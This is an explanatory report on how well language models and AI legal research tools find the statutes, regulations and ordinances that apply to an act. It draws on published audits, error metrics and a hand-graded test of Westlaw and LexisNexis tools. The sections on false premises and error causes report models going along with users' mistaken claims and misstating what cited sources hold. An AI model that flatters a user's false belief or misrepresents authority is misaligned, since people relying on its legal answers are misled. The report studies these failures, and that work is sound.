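# How accurately language models and AI legal research tools find the rules that apply

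## What it means to find the applicable rule, and how errors are counted

Legal research means finding the law that governs a situation and deciding what it requires. Lawyers in the United States have long done most of it on two subscription databases, Westlaw and LexisNexis. In late 2023 the companies that run them began selling tools that answer legal questions in prose. These tools use large language models, programs like the one behind ChatGPT that learn from large amounts of text how to produce more of it. Other people ask a chatbot their legal questions directly instead of using the legal products. Developers also connect these models to software that lets them take actions, such as placing orders or filing forms. A model connected this way is called an AI agent.

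All of these users need the system to find the applicable rule, meaning any statute, regulation, ordinance or binding administrative order that governs the act in question. The rules that cause trouble are often obscure, such as a licensing requirement in a county code or an agency order that covers a single place. Judging how well a system handles these rules requires knowing where they are found and what counts as missing one.

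### Where the rules sit

Congress passes statutes, and the United States Code collects most of the lasting ones in some 54,000 sections. Congress often authorises federal agencies to write regulations, which contain much of the detail. Under the usual procedure, described in the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026), an agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, takes public comments for 30 days or more, and then publishes a final text. A valid rule made this way binds everyone "to the same extent as a congressional statute", in the words of a 1987 appeals court decision. Agencies also issue guidance, such as interpretations and policy statements, which can skip the comment stage. Guidance does not generally bind the public on its own, but it often shows how the agency interprets the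 binding rules.

The federal regulations alone fill over 48,000 sections and 175,000 pages, according to Executive Order 14294, which President Trump signed in May 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The order also states that probably nobody knows how many separate crimes those pages contain. Its figure of hundreds of thousands deserves some caution, because the order was written to support deregulation and does not name the source of the figure. Its claim that many of these offences carry strict liability, meaning that a court can convict a person who had no guilty intent, is easier to accept.

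State law is far larger than federal law. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) describes StateCodes, a collection built from the 2023 codes. It holds the statutes of all 50 states (488 million words in 1.8 million sections) and the regulations of 45 states (268 million words in 2.2 million sections). The state statutes alone have about sixty times as many characters as the United States Code. Someone reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need roughly 25 years to read the whole collection. States also organise their law differently, with about 4,700 statutory sections in the collection for Illinois and nearly 160,000 for California.

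Cities and counties add their own ordinances on zoning, housing, noise, animals and business licences, and no single source holds them all. Commercial vendors host most of the codes on websites designed for reading one page at a time. To gather the codes of 9,239 cities and counties, about seven million pages, Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues (2026), in *Freeing the Law with LOCUS*, had to write separate download routines for the different vendors. One ordinance in their collection bars direct sellers from working within the city without a permit, an ordinary rule that an out-of-town business or its software would fail to look for. Peskoff and colleagues point out that when state, county and city rules overlap, it is often not obvious which one controls, and the answer can depend on the subject.

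The same rule can also appear in different kinds of legal sources in different states. Most states that let unemployed people satisfy the job-search requirement by looking for part-time work do so by statute, but Utah, Oregon and Nevada do so through regulations or agency policy. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) found this when a tool that searched only statutes returned nothing for those three states.

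Several layers of rules can apply to a single act, such as a hobbyist flying a small drone from a national park. Federal aviation rules treat the drone as an aircraft whatever its size. A federal statute, 49 U.S.C. 44809, makes an exception for limited recreational flying, and an advisory circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) covers the same flights. A commercial pilot would look to Part 107 of the FAA's regulations instead. Even if a flight complies with these rules, the park may prohibit it, because 36 CFR 1.5 lets a superintendent close the park to drones. The National Park Service's *Reference Manual #60* (2024) requires each park to put a closure in its compendium, which the Service describes elsewhere as "a set of park-specific regulations". The order for the National Mall and Memorial Parks in Washington, for example, forbids launching, landing or operating an unmanned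 aircraft there unless the superintendent approves in writing.

Outside the park, state and city law also applies. The FAA's *State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Fact Sheet* (2023) says that only the federal government may regulate air safety and the efficient use of airspace, but that states are generally free to regulate other matters. An article on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, explains that local land-use law can govern where drones take off and land. A hobbyist who thoroughly researched only aviation law could therefore still commit an offence.

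### Knowing, retrieving and applying

Studies of legal AI often report one score for three separate tasks, which the drone flight illustrates. A system first has to identify that parks can ban drones, or it won't look for a ban. It then has to retrieve the current compendium for this particular park. Last, it has to apply the text to the facts. The Mall's order covers launching, landing or operating an aircraft "from or on" the park's land and water, so the third task includes deciding whether the order applies to a pilot who stands on a city pavement and flies over the grass.

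Deciding whether a rule applies includes checking the dates it covers. Michigan's code still contains a formula for unemployment benefits that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000. A system can retrieve that section, quote it accurately, and still be wrong about current Michigan law.

Hariri and Ho measured the second and third tasks separately. For a sample of questions, they checked by hand whether the right section was among the five that the search step returned, and whether the model then picked it out and answered correctly. *R²-Searcher* (2026), a paper on search agents in general, makes the same distinction. It holds that good retrieval does not guarantee correct reasoning, but that correct reasoning requires correct retrieval. The second claim is too strong for yes-or-no legal questions, because a model can retrieve the wrong section and still say "yes" when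 the answer happens to be yes. A benchmark that grades only the final answer will count the rule as found, even though the model never saw it.

The amount of this work a system attempts depends on its design. In closed-book use, the model answers from what it learned in training, without consulting any documents. It may identify a rule and even recite it, but it has no text to check. Closed-book answers are weakest on obscure law, because the training data may contain little or nothing about it.

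Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches for relevant text before the language model answers. In Hariri and Ho's version, they cut each section of law into passages of up to 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). An embedding model converted each passage and the question into lists of numbers, with similar meanings getting similar lists. The system then found the five passages closest to the question and gave the language model the full sections they came from, along with the question. This lets the model quote the law, but it sees at most five sections. Similar wording is also a poor guide to legal relevance, because a statute from a neighbouring state or from last decade may read almost identically to the one that applies.

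An agent searches repeatedly. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) reproduces the full instructions for one such system, built for general rather than legal questions. The agent searches, gets short extracts, opens the passages that look useful, evaluates them, and searches again. When results are poor or start repeating, its instructions let it reword the query, add a name, date or number from an earlier result, break the question into a narrower one, or stop and answer from what it already has. *LRAS* (2026), which applies the idea to law, also ends the loop once the agent decides it has enough information.

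Knowing when to stop is harder in a search for prohibitions. An agent looking for a filing deadline can stop when it finds the deadline, but if it is checking whether anything forbids an act, no passage can show that the search is complete. It stops when it judges that it has looked enough, and whether that judgement can be trusted depends on the agent's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right.

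### Hallucination, and the error it leaves out

"Hallucination" usually means that a model has made something up, but vendors of legal tools have used the word in several narrower ways. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a hand-graded audit of commercial research products, precisely defines a hallucination as an answer that contains a false statement or falsely claims that a source supports a statement. The audit grades each answer for correctness, meaning that it is factually right and relevant. It then grades the correct answers for groundedness, meaning that the sources they cite support them.

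Magesh and colleagues illustrate their definition with the question of whether the Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. "Yes", citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, is correct and grounded. "Yes", citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is correct but misgrounded, and counts as a hallucination. "Yes" with no citation is ungrounded, which they class as incomplete. Counting misgrounded answers as hallucinations matters because a link to a real document proves very little. When they asked LexisNexis's tool for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned a real case, apparently because a party was named Luther.

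This definition covers fabricated authority, meaning a cited case, statute or regulation that does not exist or does not say what the answer claims. It mostly excludes omission, the failure to report a rule that exists and applies, because Magesh and colleagues count a partly complete answer as correct if nothing in it is false. For example, if a user asked for the rules on flying a drone at the Mall, an answer that accurately described and properly cited the FAA's requirements but left out the park's closure would count as both correct and grounded. (It would fail if it also said that the flight was legal.) The "incomplete" category would not include this answer either, since it holds only refusals and answers without citations. This was a reasonable choice for a study of false statements, but a tool with a low hallucination rate could still miss many rules.

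The two errors also differ in how easily a reader can detect them. A reader who looks up a fabricated statute will find that it doesn't exist, but a reader has nothing to look up when a tool omits one. Afane and colleagues had this problem when they audited their own tool, because a wrong "yes" came with a section number and some reasoning that they could check, while a wrong "no" came with neither.

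### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Counting both kinds of error requires a set of questions with known answers. For example, a test might have 100 questions of the form "does any rule forbid or restrict this act?", with a rule applying in 40 of them. If a system flags 50 questions as restricted and 30 of those flags are right, the other 20 are false alarms. The system missed 10 questions where a rule applied and was right not to flag the remaining 40.

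Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 30 correct flags plus 40 correct decisions not to flag, out of 100 answers, or 70%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 30 out of 50, or 60%. Recall is the share of real rules that the system found, 30 out of 40, or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), which here is 0.90/1.35, or 67%. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average is, so high recall can't make up for very low precision.

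Other systems facing the same 100 questions show what each score hides.

| System | Flags | Rules missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 50 | 10 | 20 | 70% | 60% | 75% | 67% |
| A more reticent one | 30 | 20 | 10 | 70% | 67% | 50% | 57% |
| Always answers "yes" | 100 | 0 | 60 | 40% | 40% | 100% | 57% |
| Always answers "no" | 0 | 40 | 0 | 60% | undefined | 0% | 0% |

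A system that always answers "yes" has perfect recall without doing any legal research. Afane and colleagues include this baseline in their comparison, which is good practice because a real product should at least beat it. The reticent system has the same accuracy as the first system but misses twice as many rules, and its F1 score is the same as the always-"yes" baseline's.

These scores also depend on how common rules are among the questions. Suppose the same 40 restricted acts were among 1,000 questions instead of 100, and the example system still caught three quarters of the rules and raised a false alarm on a third of the harmless acts. Recall would stay at 75%, but precision would drop to about 9%, because there would be 320 false alarms and only 30 correct flags. The system that always says "no" would reach 96% accuracy. Benchmarks tend to have a more even mix of answers than real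 life does; in the one that Afane and colleagues used, about half the answers are "yes". Yes-or-no scoring also works poorly for acts like the drone flight, where several rules apply, because a system that finds only one of them gets full marks.

In a legality check, an AI agent looks for rules that forbid an act or attach conditions to it before going ahead. This check depends chiefly on recall. A false alarm comes with a citation, so the agent or its owner can read the section, see that it concerns something else, and continue after losing some time. If the agent misses a rule, it acts without knowing about it, and an agent that acts thousands of times will repeat the mistake wherever that rule applies. Ignorance may also be no defence. Executive Order 14294 directs federal agencies to be lenient toward people who did not know a regulation existed, but it doesn't govern state or city enforcement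 and leaves civil penalties available. Precision still matters, because an owner whose agent halts before every purchase will soon switch the check off. However, a second, more careful reading of the flagged rules can remove false alarms but can't recover a rule the search missed.

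## Tests of what models remember: well-known and obscure law

The simplest way to test what law a model remembers is to ask it closed-book questions and check the answers. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues were the first to do this on a large scale, in *Large Legal Fictions* (2024). They sent more than 800,000 queries about American federal court cases to four models from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. On questions whose answers the researchers could look up, GPT-4 gave a false answer 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. Developers have long since replaced all four models, so these percentages are out of date. For an agent that has to find an obscure rule, it matters more that the models remembered famous law better than obscure law.

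Dahl and colleagues sampled 5,000 cases from each level of the federal courts: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals (most of which cover a region called a circuit) and the district courts, where trials take place. They balanced the sample by year and, in the lower courts, by circuit or state. The researchers then asked language models fourteen kinds of question about these cases. The easy ones required facts from the top of an opinion, such as the court, the judge who wrote it, or its citation (the volume and page where it appears). Harder ones required the model to say whether the court affirmed or reversed the decision below, or to give a genuine quotation. The hardest required it to say whether two cases agree, or to state a case's central holding, the legal principle it stands for.

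The 58% is therefore an average across different tasks, including trivia that a lawyer would look up, and not the chance that GPT-4 got an ordinary legal question wrong. But GPT-4 did hardly better on questions of substance. When asked whether two Supreme Court cases agreed, it was wrong 45% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Two ways to count false answers

For nine of the fourteen kinds of question, existing databases held the right answers. Dahl and colleagues set each model to return its most probable response and counted the share of responses that differed from the known answer. They counted a refusal as a non-hallucination because it contains no false statement.

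No database held the answers to the other five kinds of question, which included the central holding. For these, the researchers asked each question twice, at a setting that lets the response vary, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two responses contradicted each other. On 100 test pairs, GPT-4 agreed with two human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. Two contradictory answers can't both be true, so every contradiction reveals at least one error. The method misses any mistake that a model makes consistently. For example, GPT-4 rarely contradicted itself about what happened after a Supreme Court decision, because it tended to say that the case ended there, although many cases go back to a lower court.

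Dahl and colleagues treat the contradiction rate as a lower bound on the hallucination rate. Strictly, a contradiction proves only that at least one of the two answers is false, so GPT-4's 60% contradiction rate on Supreme Court holdings guarantees errors in only 30% of single answers. The true rate was far above either figure. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, checked 300 of the four models' holdings by hand against Westlaw and found only 42 correct, even though the sample favoured answers that had passed the contradiction test. The test had flagged 185 of the 300 and passed 115, so at least 73 of the answers that passed were wrong.

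### Famous cases and the rest

Across all four models, hallucinations were least common for Supreme Court cases and most common for district court cases. Part of this difference comes from the questions themselves. When asked which court decided a case, the models made almost no mistakes on Supreme Court cases, but the citation in the question reveals the answer, because one series of volumes prints all of that court's opinions and no others. On the same question, GPT-4 was wrong about half the time for the courts of appeals, where it had 13 courts to choose from, and 83% of the time for the district courts, where it had 94.

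On another task, the hallucination rate alone doesn't show how much worse GPT-4 does on obscure cases than on well-known ones. Dahl and colleagues gave the model three worked examples, then a case name, and asked for the citation. The table shows its responses, and the last column is what remains after subtracting false answers and refusals.

| Court | False citation | Declined to answer | Correct citation |
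|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 68.9% | 17.5% | 13.6% |
| Courts of appeals | 46.8% | 52.7% | 0.5% |
| District courts | 27.0% | 72.9% | 0.1% |

GPT-4 could supply almost none of the district courts' citations and usually declined to guess, so it did best on those courts by hallucination rate alone. Declining is better for a lawyer who wants to avoid citing an invented case, but it wouldn't help an agent that has to find the rule.

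To test the effect of fame directly, Dahl and colleagues ranked Supreme Court cases by how central they are in the network of citations between cases. A case ranks high when many others cite it, especially if those are heavily cited themselves. The models hallucinated less about more prominent cases. For GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, hallucinations fell much more steeply from around the 90th percentile, so these models' advantage on famous law was concentrated in the top tenth of Supreme Court cases.

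When a model gave the wrong author for a Supreme Court opinion, it tended to name one of a few justices. Llama 2 tended to name Justice Story and PaLM 2 Justice McLean, both of whom sat in the nineteenth century. A similar tendency with statutes would lead a model to give a large state's rule when asked about a small state whose rule it had not learned.

The models did best on Supreme Court decisions from 1953 to 1969 and worst on the oldest and newest ones. Their weakness on new law is a particular concern for regulations, which agencies often amend.

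The models' accuracy on the federal courts of appeals mostly tracked the courts' reputations. They did best on the circuits that include California, New York, Pennsylvania and Maine, and tended to do worse on those in the middle of the country. The exception was the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential of these courts, and on which the models did worst of all. Dahl and colleagues describe this as surprising and don't explain it. The reason may be that the court hears many technical challenges to federal agency rules, which specialists follow closely but few other people write about. If so, a court's influence among lawyers is a poor guide to how much the training data covers its law, at least for federal regulation.

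### Questions with false premises

People who research unfamiliar law often start from a mistaken belief. Dahl and colleagues tested whether models go along with such beliefs by asking what a judge argued in a dissent the judge never wrote, and what year the Supreme Court overruled a case it never overruled. In a separate test, they invented cases with plausible names, such as *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*, and asked whether they were real. The table gives the share of responses that went along with the falsehood.

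| Model | Invented dissent (Supreme Court) | Invented overruling (Supreme Court) | Invented case (courts of appeals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69% | 53% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 82% | 80% |
| PaLM 2 | 99% | 100% | 67% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 3% | 0% |

Llama 2's scores look excellent, but it often rejected the premise by denying that the case or the judge existed, although both were real. When the question came with three worked examples, it denied the existence of every real case in the sample. GPT-4 also tended to deny that real cases existed, rejecting about a quarter of the appeals cases when given no examples. Both models behaved somewhat like a system that always answers "no", which would score perfectly on false premises but wrongly deny true ones.

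The invented overruling is the most worrying of the three for an agent. An owner who wrongly believes that the city dropped its permit requirement might ask an agent when that happened, which is the same kind of question. If the agent answers with a year, it won't look for the requirement, which is still in force.

### Why rare facts are hard to learn

Models learn facts largely through repetition. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues showed this for general knowledge in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). For each test question, they counted the training documents that mentioned the same people, places or things as the question and its answer. Accuracy rose with the count, and they found evidence that the relationship is causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer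 questions about those facts competitively from memory. Developers have since improved models in ways other than making them bigger, so the estimate is a weak forecast, but accuracy probably still depends on how often a fact appears in the training data.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that some of these errors are statistically unavoidable. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday, which a model can learn only by seeing them. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) contrasts these with systematic facts, such as the sum of two numbers, which follow from underlying rules.

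The argument assumes that the training data is a random sample of documents, each stating one fact. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method from 1953, gives the chance that the next document would state a fact missing from the sample. That chance is roughly the share of documents whose fact appears exactly once, which researchers call the monofact rate. Intuitively, each of these facts was new when it turned up, so a high share of them shows that new facts are still turning up often.

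Next, suppose that the model is calibrated, which here means not that its confidence matches its accuracy but that it produces each kind of text about as often as that text occurs in the world. Such a model has to devote the same share of its output to facts it has never seen. But it has no way to tell the true unseen facts from false statements that look just like them, and the false ones are far more numerous. Nearly all of that share therefore goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala's bound is

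hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300F/H − 7/√n

where M is the monofact rate, C measures how far the model departs from calibration, F is the number of true facts, H is the number of possible false statements and n is the number of training documents. For example, take a million documents, of which 200,000 state a fact found nowhere else, and suppose that possible falsehoods outnumber facts by 100,000 to one. M is then 20%, the third term is 0.3% and the last is 0.7%. A perfectly calibrated model would produce falsehoods at least 19% of the time.

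The same reasoning implies that some errors are avoidable. Kalai and Vempala note that the titles of published articles mostly appear many times, because other articles cite them, so there is no statistical reason a model must invent them. The same is true of leading Supreme Court cases. But the fee for a vendor's permit in a small county may appear on only one web page, which makes it much more like a fact that occurs once in the training data.

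The bound is a limited guide to legal errors. In its basic form it describes what a model writes unprompted, and Kalai and Vempala treat answers to questions as an extension. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), which tested the bound experimentally, found that the strength of each term varied a good deal with the model and the data, and recommends interpreting the bound qualitatively. The bound also allows a low hallucination rate when C is large. Developers can train a model to decline when it is unsure, which lowers its hallucination rate but makes it less calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense. For example, GPT-4's refusals to answer questions about district court citations reduced its false answers, but it still didn't know the law.

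### From court cases to statutes and regulations

Dahl and colleagues tested only case law, but the rules an agent must check are mostly in statutes, regulations and ordinances. Their percentages don't apply to these, since a regulation has no dissent and no single named author. More importantly, every question supplied the name of a case. An agent checking whether an act is legal has to find the relevant rule itself, and none of the fourteen tasks measured whether a model would think of a relevant authority unprompted.

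The dependence on repetition should carry over to law, but it will affect some parts of a rule more than others. Legal codes follow patterns, so a model that has read the landlord and tenant law of forty states can reasonably guess that another state also sets a deadline for returning a deposit. The number of days and the section number are arbitrary, so the model must have seen them to know them.

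*Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from late 2024 on 100 requests for legal advice from Reddit, rewritten as short scenarios. The requests covered housing, jobs, family matters, crime and traffic. For each scenario, the models had to give an answer, the exact provision behind it and a summary of that provision. Lawyers then looked up each provision and compared it with the summary. For Los Angeles, 45% of the responses contained a hallucination and 24% contained a serious one. The rates were higher for London and Sydney.

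Across the three cities, only 0.5% of responses cited a law that did not exist. The errors were in the section numbers and the summaries. In one case, a model correctly said that a California landlord has 21 days to return a deposit but cited the wrong subsection. Tests abroad had similar results. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), models invented 67% of the precedents they cited in essays but only 15% of the statutes. In *CLaw* (2025), models' accuracy on Chinese statutes was about two thirds lower for paragraphs than for articles. With codified law, a wrong description of a real statute is therefore a greater concern than an invented statute.

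Los Angeles is also an easy test, because California is the most populous state and four of its codes accounted for 156 of the 274 laws that the models cited there. Models may do worse on less prominent law. In Sydney, all 32 responses that cited a state tenancy act were wrong, compared with 39% of those that cited a national employment act.

The scoring also hides some omissions. Curran and colleagues let the models respond that no written law applied, and did not count that response as a hallucination. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave it in 25 of its 100 Los Angeles scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave it once, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. Some of Gemini's 25 responses may have been right, but many were probably missed rules, since the other two models cited a law in almost every scenario. Excluding these responses raises Gemini's hallucination rate from 48% to 64%, while the other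 two models stay at about 45%. An agent that used Gemini's answers as a legality check would have gone ahead in all 25 scenarios.

### Newer models

Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence on how models' memory for cases has changed. They gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight successive default models of the free ChatGPT service, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, and checked over 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as fabricated if the case did not exist, or if the name belonged to one case and the volume and page to another. The fabrication rate fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

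The cited cases also became less famous. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had itself been cited more than 500 times, while the median for GPT-4o was as low as 105. GPT-4o still invented fewer cases, so it has almost certainly learned more of the obscure ones, which means the prominence effect has shrunk for case law. It is harder to say by how much, because a model drafting a brief can stick to cases it remembers, whereas Dahl and colleagues picked the cases at random. The check also covered only whether a case existed under the cited name, so a real case cited for something it never held would pass.

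The results for state statutes are worse. Without retrieval, one model's F1 score on LaborBench, a question set that Hariri and Ho built from state unemployment law, ranged from 0.32 for Louisiana to 0.59 for Mississippi. Because the test has an even mix of yes and no answers, always answering "yes" would score about 0.67 overall, which is higher than the model's score in its best state.

Prominence doesn't explain the order of the states very well. Mississippi, a small state whose law gets little national attention, came first. Some of the variation may come from the answer key, because Afane and colleagues found that the Department of Labor's official answers leave out a meaningful number of valid provisions. The wording of each state's law and how closely it follows the common pattern could also matter.

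There is less evidence on federal regulations and local ordinances. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) reports that leading models wrote correct citations 60% of the time for printed federal statutes, 47% for state statutes and 39% for regulations and similar agency material. The prominence effect would predict this order, but the test measured whether models followed the format in the standard citation manual, and a model can format a citation without knowing what the section requires. Peskoff and colleagues note that ordinances are largely absent from existing machine-readable collections, so AI companies' training data probably cover them thinly too, though the companies may have text that those collections lack.

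Models from 2026 are clearly stronger in general, and the best one in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) answered 90.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly. But no published test appears to repeat the random draw of *Large Legal Fictions* with current models, or to extend it to county codes. It is therefore unknown how much a rule's prominence affects accuracy today for the rules an agent is most likely to miss.

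### What search changes

A model needs to remember less of the law when it is given the text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues found that retrieval made accuracy less dependent on how often a fact appeared in the training data. In *GRACE* (2026), a test on Canadian statutes, two small models gave answers closer to the reference answers when they were given the text of the act.

Hariri and Ho found that scores varied starkly from state to state with or without retrieval, and that retrieval affected some states' scores differently from others'. With retrieval, the model no longer has to remember the law, so its score depends on whether the search finds the right section and whether the model can interpret it.

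A web search can return only what is online in a form the search engine can find, and it will tend to favour pages that many people read and link to. Blog posts about California tenancy law are easy to find, but a county's ordinance on a vendor's website may not be. The prominence effect can therefore reappear in the search results, a problem that a prepared collection of statutes avoids.

Memory also determines what the agent searches for. An agent that has read about many towns requiring permits for door-to-door sales will probably check whether another town does, even if it has never seen that town's code. A model's general knowledge is useful for this systematic part of the law, where similar rules recur from place to place. If one county has an unusual rule that no other place has copied, nothing the model learned in training would prompt it to search for that rule.

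## Hand-graded tests of commercial research tools

Westlaw and LexisNexis hold cases, statutes and regulations in their own databases, so a tool that searches these should find an obscure section as easily as a famous one. The companies marketed their first AI research tools on this basis. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from Lexis+ AI, launched in October 2023. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, wrote that it avoids hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content. Neither company published evidence for these claims. In the spring of 2024, Magesh and colleagues ran the first systematic test of the tools.

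### How the audit worked

The researchers put together 202 questions. They took 20 from a bar exam preparation course and 20 from LegalBench, an existing collection of legal tests, and wrote or adapted the rest.

| Group | Questions | What they covered |
|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | Bar exam problems, well-known rules and doctrines, how one Supreme Court case treated another |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Issues on which federal appeals courts disagree, recent changes in the law, local court rules, questions the Supreme Court settled between 2000 and 2019 |
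| False premise | 22 | Requests for cases that support a mistaken or absurd claim, and questions about a fictional judge |
| Factual recall | 30 | The year, author or citation of a case |

The researchers registered their questions publicly before testing, so they could not pick questions that the tools had already failed. They later reworded a few, but report that leaving those out hardly changes the hallucination rates.

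Between 22 March and 22 April 2024, the researchers pasted each question into a new conversation in Lexis+ AI and in Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches guides written by the company's lawyers rather than the law itself. In late May, the researchers tested Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which searches cases, statutes and regulations. They also put the same questions to GPT-4 closed-book, with instructions to cite cases and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". The commercial tools didn't get these instructions, so the comparison may make GPT-4 look less cautious than it would have been without them.

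Three people with legal expertise divided the answers among them and graded each as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated. A fourth regraded a random sample of 48 without seeing the first grades and agreed on 41 (85.4%). Two graders assigning grades at random in the same proportions would agree on roughly 37%. Cohen's kappa, the share of possible agreement beyond chance that the graders reached, was 0.77, which researchers usually consider substantial. Still, about one answer in seven could have received a different grade from another grader, so differences of a few points between tools mean little.

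### What the tools got right and wrong

The table gives the results for the three commercial tools. Its fourth column excludes incomplete answers (refusals and answers without citations) and shows how many of the rest contained a hallucination.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 words |
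| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 45% | 175 words |

Published figures for the same test vary slightly. For example, Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the university's own summary, puts Westlaw's hallucination rate above 34%. With 202 questions, chance could move Lexis+ AI's rate by about five points either way and Westlaw's by six or seven, so chance alone doesn't explain the gap between them on this set of questions.

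GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the commercial tools, but Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI improved on it mainly by answering fewer questions. The answers those two did give were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Only Lexis+ AI both answered most questions and made clearly fewer errors in those answers.

The tools did slightly worse on questions specific to a place or time, but hallucinations were also common on general questions such as bar exam problems. They did best on questions with false premises. When asked for a case showing that negligent government action can violate the right to due process, Lexis+ AI corrected the premise and cited cases. It also caught an outdated assumption in a question about the deadline for certain retaliation claims and cited the section that Congress had since amended, which is the kind of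 change a legality check needs to find.

The graders scored questions with false premises generously in one way. If a tool replied that it could find nothing on the topic, they marked the answer correct because the case the user wanted did not exist. An agent checking whether something is legal may take the same reply to mean that no rule applies.

### Why longer answers contain more errors

Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, and Magesh and colleagues point out that a longer answer has more statements that could be false. If each statement has the same chance p of being false, independently of the others, then an answer with n statements contains at least one false statement with probability

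1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For example, if 2% of a tool's statements are false, an answer with 10 statements has an 18% chance of containing at least one false statement, and an answer with 20 has a 33% chance.

Westlaw's answers were 1.6 times as long as those of Lexis+ AI. If Lexis+ AI had written answers that long with the same error rate per word, about 31% of its complete answers would have contained a hallucination, up from 21%. Westlaw's rate was 44%, so by this rough estimate from the published figures, length explains less than half of the gap. Length explains none of Ask Practical Law AI's poor result, since that tool wrote the shortest answers. The estimate is rough because errors tend to cluster in answers where the search went wrong.

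The scoring also favors short answers. An answer on the drone flight that listed five applicable rules and misdescribed one would count as hallucinated, while an answer that correctly described only one rule would count as accurate. An agent looking for prohibitions would find the first answer more useful, since it could look up all five.

### Where the errors came from

The researchers could not trace any error with certainty because these products are closed systems. But each tool lists the documents it retrieved, so the researchers could compare those documents with the answer and judge what had probably gone wrong.

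Some errors began in the search. When asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI returned guides to motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, because it matched the procedure named in the question. The tool would have had to work out before searching that the case depended on negligence. An agent checking whether an act is legal faces the same difficulty, since someone who wants to sell lemonade from a cart will describe the cart, not the licensing, zoning and food safety laws that govern it.

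In other cases the tool had a relevant document but got its content wrong. When asked about property in the online game *Second Life*, Westlaw's tool answered that a court had recognised players' full ownership of the digital content they created. In the cited passage, the court was describing what the defendant, the game's owner, had announced. Westlaw's tool also answered that an appeals court had found 18 U.S.C. 3583 unconstitutional, when the court had rejected that argument. This mistake is especially bad for a legality check because it leads the user to ignore a law still in force.

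A tool can also read a document correctly but give it the wrong legal weight. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law that made unauthorised camping on state land a misdemeanour, and cited *Byrd v. State*, the case in which the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down. An agent relying on this answer would have seen a prohibition that no longer existed. This false alarm is easier to recover from than the error about 18 U.S.C. 3583.

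One answer can combine several faults, as when Westlaw's tool invented part of a bankruptcy rule. Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure sets deadlines for complaints about whether bankruptcy cancels a debt. The tool answered that a paragraph of the rule calls these deadlines jurisdictional, which would mean a court cannot hear a late complaint. The rule has no such paragraph, and the Supreme Court held in *Kontrick v. Ryan* (2004) that the deadlines under a related rule were not jurisdictional. The mistake apparently came from a 1996 bankruptcy court decision that the search retrieved. That decision is probably no longer good law, and the model attributed its content to the rule itself.

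Magesh and colleagues report the share of each tool's hallucinations that each cause contributed to. Multiplying that share by the tool's hallucination rate gives the number of hallucinations per 100 questions that the cause contributed to. A hallucination can have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than the hallucination rate.

| Cause of a hallucinated answer, per 100 questions | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
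|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Source that does not govern the question | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Misreading or faulty reasoning | 5 | 20 | 8 |
| Agreeing with a mistaken user | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The tools differed little on the first two causes. Westlaw's extra errors came almost entirely from misreading or faulty reasoning, even though its searches often returned relevant documents. A better language model would probably fix many of these errors, and Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4, which newer models now outperform. Poor retrieval may be harder to fix, because even a model that reads perfectly can't read a section the search didn't return.

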